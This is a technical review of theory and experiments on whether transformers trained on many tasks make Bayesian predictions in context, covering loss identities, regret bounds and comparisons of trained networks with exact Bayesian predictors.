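Prediction needs more memory when the unknown quantity is continuous. In *Finite-Memory Prediction as Well as the Empirical Mean*, Dar and Feder (2011) studied machines with $S$ states that predict an arbitrary sequence of real numbers. They compared the squared error with that of the best constant prediction, the sequence's mean, and proved that for large $S$ the excess is at least of order $S^{-2/3}$. In the 2014 journal version, they state that a machine with exponentially fading memory attains this rate. At this rate, halving the excess takes about 2.8 times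 as many states. For binary sequences, Meron and Feder (2004) derived bounds for deterministic and randomised machines in *Finite-memory universal prediction of individual sequences*. Ingber and Feder (2006) improved the lower bound for deterministic machines under log loss in *Prediction of Individual Sequences using Universal Deterministic Finite State Machines*.

*Learning Source Structure* cites these bounds to argue that a network with limited depth, width and training must also have some remaining regret. The bounds apply to an ordinary transformer only by analogy, because it can attend to every earlier example at each prediction, so the information available to it grows with the context. They apply directly to a model that periodically replaces its context with a summary of limited length, which is the second setting in Brösamle and Eckstein's paper. A summary with a fixed maximum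 length can take only finitely many forms. If the summary contains rounded scores for the hypotheses and no count of the examples, the model has the same memory limit as the coin-guessing machine, however many layers it uses between summaries.

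## Why would training on many tasks lead to a Bayesian predictor?

A designer has to know the hypotheses and the prior to write down the weights of a network that makes Bayesian predictions. A training algorithm uses neither and only adjusts the weights to make the outputs in the training sequences more probable. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) distinguishes two views in the theory of in-context learning, that a pretrained transformer is either an algorithm that runs on the context or an approximation to a Bayes rule. The constructions so far belong to the first view, while the second starts from the training loss.

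### What minimises the loss

Suppose a program creates each training sequence by drawing a hypothesis $h_k$ with probability $\pi_k$, sampling inputs independently of $k$, and sampling outputs from $h_k$. The network receives the context $D$ and the query $x$, but not $k$. It gives each possible output a probability $q(y \mid x, D)$, and its loss is $-\log q$ for the output that occurs.

If we generate a million sequences from each hypothesis in the example with inputs A and B, all with inputs A, B, A, A and the query A, the outputs 1, 0, 0, 1 will occur in about 72,900 sequences from $h_1$, 900 from $h_2$ and 62,500 from $h_3$. The network receives the same prompt in all 136,300 cases, so it has to make the same prediction. The query's output is 1 in about 65,610 + 90 + 31,250 = 96,950 of them, or 71.1%. This is the Bayesian prediction of 0.711, and any other prediction has a higher average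 loss on these sequences. Among sequences with the same prompt, the hypotheses already occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities, so training doesn't require anyone to calculate the posterior.

In general, the query's output, given the prompt, follows the posterior predictive $p(y \mid x, D)$. Writing $-\log q$ as $-\log p + \log(p/q)$ and averaging over outputs and prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid x, D)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x, D)] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\big]$$

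The first term on the right is the loss of the posterior predictive, which doesn't depend on the network's weights. The second is the KL divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's prediction. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the posterior predictive is the unique minimiser, except on prompts that never occur in training. In the example, a network that used the mean log-likelihood and predicted 0.616 would have a loss 0.020 nats higher on this prompt.

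If the network predicts after every example, the same argument applies at each position. With squared error instead of log loss, the minimiser is the posterior mean. In both cases, the minimiser is Bayesian over the class of tasks that the program samples from. If the program reuses a fixed list of a thousand regression tasks, the minimiser is the Bayesian predictor for those thousand, even if they originally came from a continuous distribution.

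### The cost of not knowing the hypothesis

The posterior predictive also comes with a guarantee for every individual sequence. Let $D_{i-1}$ be the first $i-1$ examples. The probabilities it gives to the successive outputs multiply to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{i-1}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k L_k$$

because each factor is the value of this sum after $i$ examples divided by its value after $i-1$, and the intermediate values cancel. By Bayes' rule, the sum also equals $\pi_j L_j / p(h_j \mid D)$ for any hypothesis $h_j$ with nonzero likelihood. Taking logarithms gives the regret against $h_j$:

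$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{i-1}) + \log L_j = \log \frac{p(h_j \mid D)}{\pi_j} \le \log \frac{1}{\pi_j}$$

The regret is the logarithm of the ratio of the hypothesis's posterior probability to its prior probability $\pi_j$. Since the posterior probability is at most 1, the regret is at most $\log(1/\pi_j)$, which is $\log K$ for a uniform prior over $K$ hypotheses.

In the example, the four outputs have predictive probabilities 0.5, 0.713, 0.201 and 0.634, for a total loss of 3.092 nats. The total loss of $h_1$ is 2.619. The difference, 0.473, equals $\log(0.535 / (1/3))$ and is well below the limit of $\log 3$, or 1.099.

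The bound holds wherever the data come from. For a million equally likely hypotheses, it is 13.8 nats in total, or 0.014 nats per prediction over 1,000 predictions. The bound doesn't automatically apply to a trained network. If the network's loss exceeds the Bayesian predictor's by an average of 0.01 nats per prediction, it loses another 10 nats over those 1,000 predictions, and this extra loss keeps growing with the context.

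### Documents with a hidden concept

Language models train mostly on documents, few of which look like lists of examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked how such training could lead to in-context learning. In their theory, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token from each. A latent concept, drawn separately for each document, determines the transition probabilities. For example, the concept behind a short biography might make a nationality likely to follow a name, and an occupation likely to follow the nationality. Predicting the next token well requires inferring the concept from the text so far.

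If the list of concepts is finite, each concept is a hypothesis about the whole text. Its likelihood therefore includes the probability of the inputs as well as the outputs, and later tokens depend on earlier ones.

A prompt strings together independent examples that share a concept, such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". As a document, this is improbable, because a new name follows each nationality where an occupation would be normal. The pretraining distribution is thus a misspecified model of the prompt, and its posterior could settle on the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues rule this out with a distinguishability condition. For examples of $\ell$ tokens and a prompt with concept $\theta^*$, every other concept $\theta$ must satisfy

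$$\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence against $\theta$ in one example, summed over its tokens. The right side bounds the error from the unnatural joins between examples. The first error term is $\log(1/c)$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the probability of each starting state. The second depends on how much the probability of the delimiter, such as a line break, can vary between concepts.

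Suppose $c$ is 0.1, which makes the first term 2.3 nats, and a wrong concept can make a move to the delimiter at most twice as likely, which adds 1.4 nats. If each token provides 0.5 nats of evidence, each example needs at least eight tokens to satisfy the condition. Adding more examples doesn't help, because each one adds another unnatural join.

Under this condition and some regularity assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove that the predictor's most probable output becomes the correct most probable output as the number of examples goes to infinity. The theorem covers only the most probable output, not the full distribution. For concepts too similar to satisfy the condition, two further theorems give a bound on the excess error rate that shrinks roughly as $1/\ell$, since similar concepts predict similar outputs. All three theorems concern the ideal predictor, because they assume that the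 language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. They don't depend on the model's architecture.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents with about ten million tokens and five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when all documents shared one concept, when transitions were random, and when prompts used concepts absent from training. The table shows results for 64 examples of ten tokens each, with vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens. The loss is the average log loss on held-out documents.

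| Network | Loss, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Loss, 100 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% | 1.59 | 67.4% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% | 1.42 | 84.6% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% | 1.43 | 88.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% | 1.44 | 95.8% |

Xie and colleagues point out that the 16-layer transformer is more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same loss, but for the smaller vocabulary the difference is within the error margins. The LSTM is a clearer case because it is much more accurate than the larger transformers even though its loss is slightly higher. This is consistent with the identity, which averages the gap to Bayes over documents. Prompts are very improbable documents, so they have little effect on the average, and two networks with nearly the same loss can behave quite differently on them.

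Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. This may be consistent with Bayesian prediction. Under the pretraining distribution, the hidden state carries over from one example to the next, so even the exact Bayesian prediction can depend on their order.

### Sampling the tasks directly

The mismatch disappears if the training sequences are lists of examples from the intended prior. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, call networks trained this way prior-data fitted networks. Their algorithm repeatedly samples a dataset from the prior, uses part of it as context, and takes a gradient step that lowers the log loss on the remaining outputs. The size of the context varies, so one network has to handle many lengths.

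Training on many tasks only requires a program that can sample from the prior. It doesn't require evaluating a likelihood or a posterior, so it also works for priors whose exact predictions would take too much computation. For continuous outputs, the network divides the range into bins that are equally probable under the prior and predicts a probability for each.

Müller and colleagues prove the log-loss identity, which applies to any network. They conclude from it that if some setting of the weights gives the exact posterior predictive, the weights with the lowest expected loss give it too. This doesn't establish that their training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent on a finite number of datasets, finds those weights. In their experiments with Gaussian processes, however, the trained networks came very close to the exact predictions.

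### Bounds for limited data and size

In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extend the Bayesian account to a broader family of processes, in which a concept controls hidden variables that can change from one example to the next. They show that a perfectly pretrained model of any architecture averages over concepts with posterior weights. For $K$ equally likely concepts, its average regret over $n$ examples is at most $(\log K)/n$. These results, like those of Xie and colleagues, concern the ideal predictor.

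For imperfect models, they bound the average total variation distance between the model's next-token distribution and the true one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound has an approximation part and a generalisation part. If some network in the family matches the true distribution exactly, the approximation part is zero, and the generalisation part falls as one over the square root of the number of training tokens, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the bound then takes about four times as much text. If no network is exact, the approximation part contains a term that falls only as one over the fourth root of the number of tokens, so halving that term takes sixteen times as much text. They assume that every concept gives every token at least some fixed positive probability, which excludes deterministic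 rules.

In a separate result, Zhang and colleagues show that networks exist whose error decreases with depth. They derive this for smooth targets, a slightly modified transformer, and tokens that are single numbers. They describe the decrease as exponential, but the exponent contains the fourth root of the depth, so doubling the exponent takes sixteen times as many layers.

If no prompt is more than $\kappa$ times as likely in use as in pretraining, a bound on the pretraining error also gives a bound for prompts. The regret per example is at most of order $\log(1/\pi)/n$ plus a term proportional to $\kappa$ times the pretraining error, where $\pi$ is the prior probability of the true concept and $n$ is the number of examples. For prompts that resemble the training sequences, $\kappa$ can be close to 1. For the kind of prompt that Xie and colleagues study, it can be so large that the bound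 is useless. If a prompt has nine joins between examples, each 100 times as likely in prompts as in documents, $\kappa$ is at least $10^{18}$.

These bounds apply to the network with the lowest average loss on the training data among networks with bounded weights. Gradient descent may find a different one.

### Two sources of error

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the error that training can remove from the error that it can't. Each prompt draws one of $K$ task families, such as linear regression, then a function $f$ from that family, and finally noisy examples of $f$. A family acts as a single hypothesis whose outputs depend on one another through the unknown function. If $M$ is the network's prediction and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ the posterior mean, the expected squared error is

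$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - M)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid D)\big]$$

The cross term vanishes because $f(x)$ averages to $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ given the prompt. Wakayama and Suzuki call the first term on the right the Bayes gap. The second term, the posterior variance, is the same for every network, and only more examples in the context can reduce it. The identity holds for any bounded predictor, so it applies to the networks that training produces.

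Their bound on the Bayes gap applies to one simplified architecture. A feed-forward network turns each example into $m$ positive features that add up to one. Uniform attention averages these over the context, and a decoder computes the prediction from the average and the query. Training uses $N$ prompts with up to $n_{\max}$ examples each. For the weights with the lowest training loss, the expected Bayes gap is at most of order

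$$m^{-2\beta/d} + \frac{m}{n_{\max} N} + \frac{1}{N}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ counts the numbers in one example and $\beta \le 1$ measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction depends on the prompt. The first term is the approximation error, which stays in place if $m$ is fixed. The second reflects the total number of training examples. The third depends only on the number of prompts, so longer prompts can't fully replace a greater variety of tasks.

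With five-dimensional inputs and $\beta = 1$, $d$ is 6 and the best $m$ grows as the total number of examples to the power 3/4. Halving the first two terms then requires sixteen times as many examples. For 12.8 million prompts of 15 examples, as in one of their experiments, this $m$ would be about 1.6 million, ignoring constants. The GPT-2-style transformer they trained on those prompts had a hidden size of only 256 and still came close to the Bayesian predictions, so the bound is a very loose guide to size. But a formula with the same dependence on $n_{\max}N$ and $N$ fit well to the gaps they measured in smaller runs, while formulas with only one of the two quantities hardly fit at all.

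Their other main theorem is about the ideal predictor. When the true family has prior probability $\pi$, the expected posterior variance exceeds the best worst-case error of a predictor that knows the family by at most

$$5B^2 \left( \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, e^{-\Delta n/2} + (K-1)\, e^{-Cn} \right)$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible size of $f(x)$, and $\Delta$ is the smallest average advantage in log-likelihood that one example gives the true family over a wrong one. The constant $C$ also depends on how much this advantage varies between examples. For fixed constants, the context needed to identify the family grows only with $\log K$, so a million families require about twice as many examples as a thousand.

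The theorem assumes that the true family has this advantage at every step, whatever the earlier examples were. For linear regression against a series of nonlinear functions, Wakayama and Suzuki derive the advantage only for steps after a certain number of examples, so the exponential decline starts later.

### An average without a count

The simplified architecture also has the pooling problem. The decoder receives the average features and the query, but not the number of examples, and the features add up to one at every context length, so their sum doesn't give that number either. Wakayama and Suzuki's risk averages over all context lengths up to $n_{\max}$ with one set of weights, and the same proportions of examples can require different predictions at different lengths. In an appendix, they argue that averaging the features loses nothing, because the order of the examples is irrelevant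 and the Bayesian prediction therefore depends only on their proportions. This is correct for any single length, but not across lengths. Their proof also constructs the decoder for one fixed length.

The bound fails in a small case. Let $f$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the input always be the same, and let the noise be −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. An output of 0 is twice as likely if $f = 0$ as if $f = 1$, so the posterior mean of $f$ is 1/3 after one 0 and 1/5 after two. The network's average features are identical in both cases, so it must make the same prediction. If prompts contain one or two examples, its Bayes gap is at least 0.00196 for any width and any amount of training data, while the bound goes to zero. The smoothness condition holds here because there are finitely many contexts.

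Giving the decoder the count, or including a marked token in the average, would remove this obstacle, but the proof would then have to cover all the lengths together. With continuous inputs, examples rarely coincide, so a fine enough set of features could reveal the count through entries of size $1/n$, though the proof doesn't use this. The GPT-2-style network in the experiments has a causal mask and can get the count in other ways. The problem doesn't affect the risk identity or the theorem about identifying the family, because neither involves the architecture.

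The smoothness condition is itself restrictive. If its constant doesn't depend on $n$, it amounts to Hahn's limit on how much one example can influence a prediction, and exact Bayesian predictions exceed that limit when models are nearly tied. For mixtures of families, Wakayama and Suzuki argue only that the condition holds with high probability, once the posterior has settled on one family.

### What the identity implies for a bounded network

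The posterior predictive minimises the loss over all functions, but a transformer of fixed size can represent only some of them, so the identity may not explain what such a network will do. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) therefore derives the Bayesian predictor in the limit of infinite capacity and data, for a model class rich enough to approximate it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) treats it as an open question whether a finite transformer carries out the calculation, and tests this on tasks that have known posteriors and are too numerous to memorise.

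The identity is part of the answer because it holds for every network, not just the minimiser. Among networks of a given size, the one with the lowest expected loss therefore has the smallest average KL divergence from the posterior predictive. The explicit constructions bound this divergence. If some network of that size computes every score to within 0.01 and makes no other errors, its extra loss is at most 0.02 nats on every prompt. The best network of that size then has an average divergence of at most 0.02 nats, even if its weights are completely different. Pinsker's inequality bounds differences in probability by the square root of half the KL divergence, so the best network's probability for any outcome differs from the posterior predictive by at most 0.1 on average.

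Some errors can be large even when the average is small, though. An average gap of 0.02 nats could come from no error on 99.9% of prompts and an error of 20 nats on the rest. On prompts that never occur in training, the identity is consistent with any prediction, including the fractional posteriors that Cannella and colleagues found on longer contexts.

Training may also fail to find the best weights for the training data. The bounds by Zhang and colleagues and by Wakayama and Suzuki assume that it finds them, so they leave out this source of error. Where we can compute the exact Bayesian predictor, we can measure the network's gap to it by subtracting the predictor's loss on fresh prompts from the network's. This gap includes any error from limited size, limited data or poor optimisation.

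Cannella and colleagues made this kind of comparison for squared error, using small lists of candidate distributions. They chose lists on which even the exact Bayesian estimator has a large regret, because two nearly perfect estimators would agree anyway. The trained transformer's estimates differed from the exact Bayesian ones by much less than that regret.

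## How closely do trained transformers match the exact Bayesian answer?

The smallest class worth testing has two hypotheses. For one experiment in *Learning Source Structure*, a program generated sequences of coin tosses in which the probability of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability, and stayed the same throughout a sequence. A two-layer transformer with 116,736 parameters trained on 1.28 million of these sequences. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so after $n$ tosses with $m$ heads the exact prediction is

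$$p(\text{heads}) = 0.2 + \frac{0.6}{1 + 4^{\,n-2m}}$$

On 4,096 new sequences, the network's total loss over 256 predictions exceeded that of the formula by 0.0017 bits, with a standard error of 0.0013. (One bit is 0.693 nats.)

A second network of the same size was trained on coins whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The exact prediction after $m$ heads in $n$ tosses is then $(m+1)/(n+2)$. After three heads in ten tosses, the first network's formula gives 0.202 and the second's gives 0.333. Both networks then predicted the same test sequences, in which the probability of heads was 0.2 or 0.8. The first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, and exact predictions under the two priors differ by 2.290 bits. Since the networks have the same architecture and received the same tosses, the difference comes from what they learned in training.

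### Classes too large to list

Only the largest network came close to the exact predictor on the hidden-encoding source, which has 259 million possible assignments of labels to pairs of symbols. The table shows two training runs for each network size. The exact predictor's regret after 1,024 tokens is 0.038 bits.

| Layers | Training sequences | Gap to Bayes after 1,024 tokens, in bits | Total gap over 1,024 predictions, in bits |
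|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 million | 0.105 and 0.096 | 108 and 105 |
| 2 | 25.6 million | 0.091 and 0.082 | 100 and 99 |
| 4 | 25.6 million | 0.069 and 0.019 | 89 and 37 |
| 8 | 25.6 million | 0.0024 and 0.0018 | 9.6 and 8.5 |

Four times as much training hardly helps the two-layer network, which suggests that its size is the limit. The four-layer runs differ only in their random seeds, yet one ends with a gap nearly four times as large as the other. A four-layer network is therefore large enough to reach the smaller gap, but training didn't get it there in the worse run.

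The gap after the last token also understates how far the eight-layer network is from the exact predictor over the whole sequence. After 256 tokens, the gap is about ten times larger, at 0.025 and 0.022 bits. The paper suggests that the average over assignments is hardest to imitate at this point because the posterior over assignments is neither flat nor concentrated. Over the whole sequence, the network loses 8.5 to 9.6 bits more than the exact predictor, which is about a third of the 27.5 bits that the exact predictor loses by not knowing the assignment.

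*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (first version December 2025) uses a larger class that is easier to handle, the $20!$ (about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$) permutations of twenty symbols. As in the error-free case with ten symbols, the exact prediction for a new input is uniform over the unused outputs. A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters was trained on this task for 150,000 steps. The main measure is entropy, the average of $-\log_2 p$ under the prediction. When ten outputs remain, the exact prediction has an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. Over 2,000 new permutations, the entropy of the network's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average.

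Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, but it doesn't depend on which outputs get the probability, and near a uniform distribution small errors barely change it. The paper therefore also reports the total variation distance from the exact prediction, which is 0.027 for new inputs. If ten equally likely outputs remain, and the network gives five of them a probability of 0.1054 and the other five 0.0946, the total variation distance is 0.027 but the entropy changes by only 0.002 bits. The two measurements are thus compatible, but the total variation distance better shows the errors in single probabilities, which can be around 5% of their value. For inputs that have already appeared, where the network only has to look up the answer, the distance is below 0.0001.

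Other architectures did about as well on permutations. Mamba and LSTMs read the prompt one token at a time and keep a fixed-size state, though Mamba's updates depend more flexibly on the current input. The multilayer perceptron is a deep feed-forward network without attention that receives the whole context at once. The second task in the table is to track a process that moves at random among five hidden states, with the transition and emission probabilities given in the prompt. The third is to find the partner of a given cue among sixteen pairs.

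| Architecture | Permutations, entropy error in bits | Hidden states, entropy error in bits | Recall of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | – |

An LSTM can keep the list of used outputs in its state, so near-exact Bayesian predictions on this task are not evidence of anything specific to attention. They also don't show which algorithm a model uses, because the LSTM and the transformer must compute them differently.

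The hidden-state column is a poor basis for ranking Mamba above transformers. The same paper reports an error of 0.000075 bits for a transformer of nearly the same size that was tuned for this task, which is more than 600 times smaller than the transformer's error in the table. Tuning can apparently affect the error more than the choice between these architectures does.

### Earlier experiments with regression

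In experiments from 2023, Pathak and colleagues also trained networks on the kind of list that their theorem covers, with 5 or 20 linear rules on 20-dimensional inputs. The networks had 12 layers and a width of 256. Their predictions were compared with the exact posterior mean, with the single rule on the list that fits the prompt best, and with ordinary least squares, which ignores the list. With noise of variance 1, the networks' errors were as low, or nearly as low, as those of the two methods that use the list, and well below those of least squares.

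Two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree on every prompt, so Pathak and colleagues also measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each method they compared it with. In every setting they tried, the network was closer to the posterior mean with the true rules than to the best single rule, or to versions of either method that used rules estimated from data.

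For most prompt lengths, however, the posterior mean and the best single rule are almost the same. All the rules have length $\sqrt{20}$. If two of them are roughly perpendicular, as random directions in 20 dimensions usually are, one example gives an average of 20 nats of evidence against the wrong one. After two or three examples, the posterior has nearly always settled on one rule. The evidence that these networks average over the rules, rather than just pick the best one, therefore comes from the shortest prompts. The networks are much easier to distinguish from least squares, which needs about 20 examples to determine 20 weights. They needed far fewer, so they must have stored information about the list.

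*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) used a mixture that leaves more doubt about which family of rules produced the examples. Each rule has ten weights. The first is 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the others come from a standard normal distribution. The two signs define two families, and the exact predictor computes the probability of each family while estimating the nine unknown weights within it. The outputs have no noise, but the unknown weights obscure the sign, so the first example provides only about 2.6 nats of evidence about it on average.

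Panwar and colleagues' 12-layer transformer had almost the same error as the exact posterior mean at every prompt length. They also recovered the weights implied by the network's predictions, by keeping the prompt fixed, asking for predictions at 20 new inputs and solving the resulting linear equations. These weights were almost identical to the exact posterior mean of the weights. This is stronger evidence than equal error, because comparing the weights compares the whole function the network applies after a given prompt. Panwar and colleagues concluded that a network doesn't need to recognise the task before solving it, since the posterior-weighted average does both at once.

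They couldn't calculate the exact Bayesian answer for mixtures that included decision trees or small neural networks. For these, they showed only that a network trained on the mixture did as well as networks each trained on a single family, a result that has several possible explanations.

They also tested whether transformers have a bias toward simple functions that doesn't come from the training data. The functions were sums of waves with up to ten frequencies. When every training function could contain all ten, the network showed no bias toward low frequencies. In a second experiment, the training data mixed ten families of functions, the first with only the lowest frequency, the second with the lowest two, and so on. This time the network favoured low frequencies after short prompts. The exact Bayesian predictor has the same bias, because the lowest frequency occurs in all ten families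 and the highest in only one. When they changed the training data to favour high frequencies, the network's bias reversed.

### Simple and complex hypotheses

A Bayesian predictor can give a simple hypothesis a higher posterior probability than a complex one even if their prior probabilities are equal. For example, suppose one hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the other is that it has an unknown bias with a uniform prior. The second hypothesis includes the fair coin as a special case, so with the right bias it can fit any sequence at least as well. But it has to spread its probability over sequences with every possible number of heads. The fair-coin hypothesis therefore gives a particular sequence of 100 tosses with 50 heads about eight times the probability that the second hypothesis does. A hypothesis's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives the data, averaged over its unknown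 parameters, and it takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this preference in *In-Context Occam's Razor* by training a transformer with six layers and a width of 192 on 300-symbol sequences from Markov chains on three symbols. Half the sequences came from order-1 chains, in which the next symbol depends on the current one, and half from order-3 chains, in which it depends on the last three. Each sequence had new random transition probabilities. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain that ignores the older symbols. On new order-1 sequences, the transformer's predictions were closest to the frequencies with which each symbol had followed the current one. On new order-3 sequences, they were closest to the frequencies with which each symbol had followed the last three.

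For a chain of order $s$ on $V$ symbols, a standard approximation for long sequences gives the log marginal likelihood as

$$\log p(X \mid s) \approx \log \hat{L}_s - \frac{V^s (V-1)}{2} \log n$$

where $\hat{L}_s$ is the likelihood under the best-fitting chain of that order and $n$ is the number of symbols. With three symbols, order 1 has 6 free probabilities and order 3 has 54, so at 300 symbols the penalty for order 3 is 137 nats larger. If the true chain has order 1, the better fit of order 3 can't make up for this. If it has order 3, the advantage in fit grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually outweighs the penalty, which grows only with $\log n$.

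The approximation exaggerates order 1's advantage at this sequence length, because each of the 27 possible three-symbol histories occurs only about 11 times. Averaging over the unknown probabilities directly gives order 1 an advantage of roughly 10 to 30 nats when it is the true order. That is still enough to identify it, so the explanation holds.

The small counts also affect the measurements. Deora and colleagues compared the network's predictions with raw frequencies rather than with the exact mixture. If a symbol has followed some history in 10 of 11 cases, its raw frequency is 0.909, but the exact order-3 prediction under their prior is $(10+1)/(11+3)$, or 0.786. Exact Bayesian predictions would therefore differ noticeably from the raw frequencies. Their results show which order the network relies on, but not how close its predictions are to the Bayesian answer.

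A network trained on order-3 chains alone showed no preference for order 1, as the Bayesian account predicts. But as the share of order-1 sequences in training rose towards 90%, order-3 predictions became harder to learn, and the networks tended to treat order-3 sequences as order 1. This fits the account less well, because the exact predictor would hardly be affected. A 90% prior changes the log odds by only 2.2 nats, whereas 300 symbols from a typical order-3 chain provide tens of nats in the other direction. Larger batches reduced the problem, which also suggests that training was the cause. Size mattered too, since a six-layer network with a width of 30 learned the order-1 predictions but never the order-3 ones.

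*Learning Source Structure* compares networks with an exact Bayesian mixture of three families of Markov chains on 64 tokens. In the first family, each token is a pair of symbols that follow independent chains. In the second, each token has its own unrelated distribution over next tokens. In the third, these distributions are all variations on a shared set of token frequencies. The networks trained on 19.2 million sequences without family labels. After four tokens, the gap to the Bayesian mixture was 0.020 and 0.019 bits in two runs with two layers, and 0.005 and 0.003 bits with four layers and 3.5 million parameters.

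Four tokens are too few for a strong test of how a network weighs the families. Identifying one of three equally likely families takes 1.58 bits of information, but the first five tokens supply only 0.18 bits on average. The exact posterior is therefore near the prior on most of these prompts. The paper extends the comparison to 1,024 tokens, but with only 64 sequences per family, because the exact mixture takes so much computation. For about 59% of sequences, the exact posterior would remain split between the families with unrelated and with common frequencies even with unlimited data.

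Another experiment shows more directly that the networks use the structure of a family. When a token occurs for the first time, the context contains no example of what follows it. If the successor distributions share common frequencies, other tokens still provide evidence about what comes next. In one setting, an eight-layer network trained on such a family beat a uniform guess by 0.793 bits after 64 tokens, compared with 0.799 bits for the exact predictor. If the distributions are unrelated, a uniform guess is the exact answer, and a network trained on unrelated distributions was within about 0.0005 bits of it.

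### Prompts unlike the training data

The two-coin network's total gap of 0.0017 bits is an average over sequences with a heads probability of 0.2 or 0.8. On coins with a constant heads probability of 0.4, the exact posterior settles on 0.2, the closer of the two hypotheses, and the exact predictor's regret after 256 tosses is 0.151 bits per toss. The network's regret was lower, at 0.130 bits, so it was no longer making the Bayesian prediction for its two hypotheses.

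The network departed further from the exact predictor when the probability of heads changed from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses. The exact predictor keeps all the old evidence, so it needs about as many tosses after the change as before it to favor 0.8. One hundred tosses after the change, the network's regret was 0.174 bits lower than the exact predictor's. By then a sequence typically contains about 106 heads in 228 tosses. Training sequences of this length contain about 46 heads when the probability is 0.2 and about 182 when it is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 6 in both cases. A count near 106 almost never occurred in training, so the training loss did not constrain the network's prediction there. The network did worse than the exact predictor in the later tosses when the change came after 64. At toss 256, its regret was 0.0006 bits, while the exact predictor's was about four billionths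 of a bit.

The network trained on the uniform prior stayed within 0.009 bits of its exact formula on all of these sequences, even though a coin that changes violates that formula's assumptions just as much. Under a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, so the network's training covered all of them. The match seems to depend on whether training covered the relevant counts, not on whether the source belongs to the class.

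That may also explain why networks can reproduce the exact predictor's failures. A two-layer network with 544,256 parameters was trained only on the family of paired symbols, with a known encoding. It was then tested on sequences whose 64 tokens had been randomly relabelled, which destroys the independence of the two chains. A predictor that counted transitions between tokens would eventually learn such a source, but the exact Bayesian predictor can't, because it only considers independent chains. In the harder of two settings, its regret should in theory eventually reach 2.24 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the measured regret was 2.299 bits for the exact predictor and 2.309 for the network. The transition counts for each half of the pair, taken separately, still look like counts from the training family, so the network had probably been trained on similar ones.

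Agreement was worse on short prompts. After 32 relabelled tokens, the two-layer network's regret was 0.209 bits above the exact predictor's. The gap was 0.062 bits for two four-layer networks with the same amount of training.

The same two-layer network's predictions also stayed close to the exact predictor's after the source changed. After 256 tokens, the program replaced the transition probabilities for one or both halves of the pair without signaling the change. The table gives the regret after 1,024 tokens.

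| Test source | Exact predictor, bits | Transformer, bits |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| One half changes | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Both halves change | 0.417 | 0.416 |

In theory, changing both halves adds exactly twice as much regret as changing one. Changing both added 0.350 bits to the network's regret, and twice the amount added by changing one was 0.345 bits. Any predictor that treats the two halves separately and alike would show this doubling, so it wouldn't by itself distinguish a Bayesian predictor from many others. The sizes of the regrets are more specific evidence, because they depend on how quickly new examples outweigh old ones.

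For regression, Pathak and colleagues rescaled the rules and the inputs. If all the weights double, the true rule is no longer on the training list. The exact posterior then concentrates on the original rule, whose predictions are half the correct size. The transformer was similarly sensitive to such changes, so its errors here are roughly those of a Bayesian predictor with the training list.

Rescaling the inputs leaves the true rule on the list, so the exact predictor remains optimal, and larger inputs even make the rules easier to tell apart. The transformer's predictions held up to some extent when inputs were multiplied by 0.33, 0.5 or 2, but not by 3. The exact posterior mean was less sensitive to rescaling. The failure at 3 comes from the network, which had learned the Bayesian calculation only for inputs of about the usual size.

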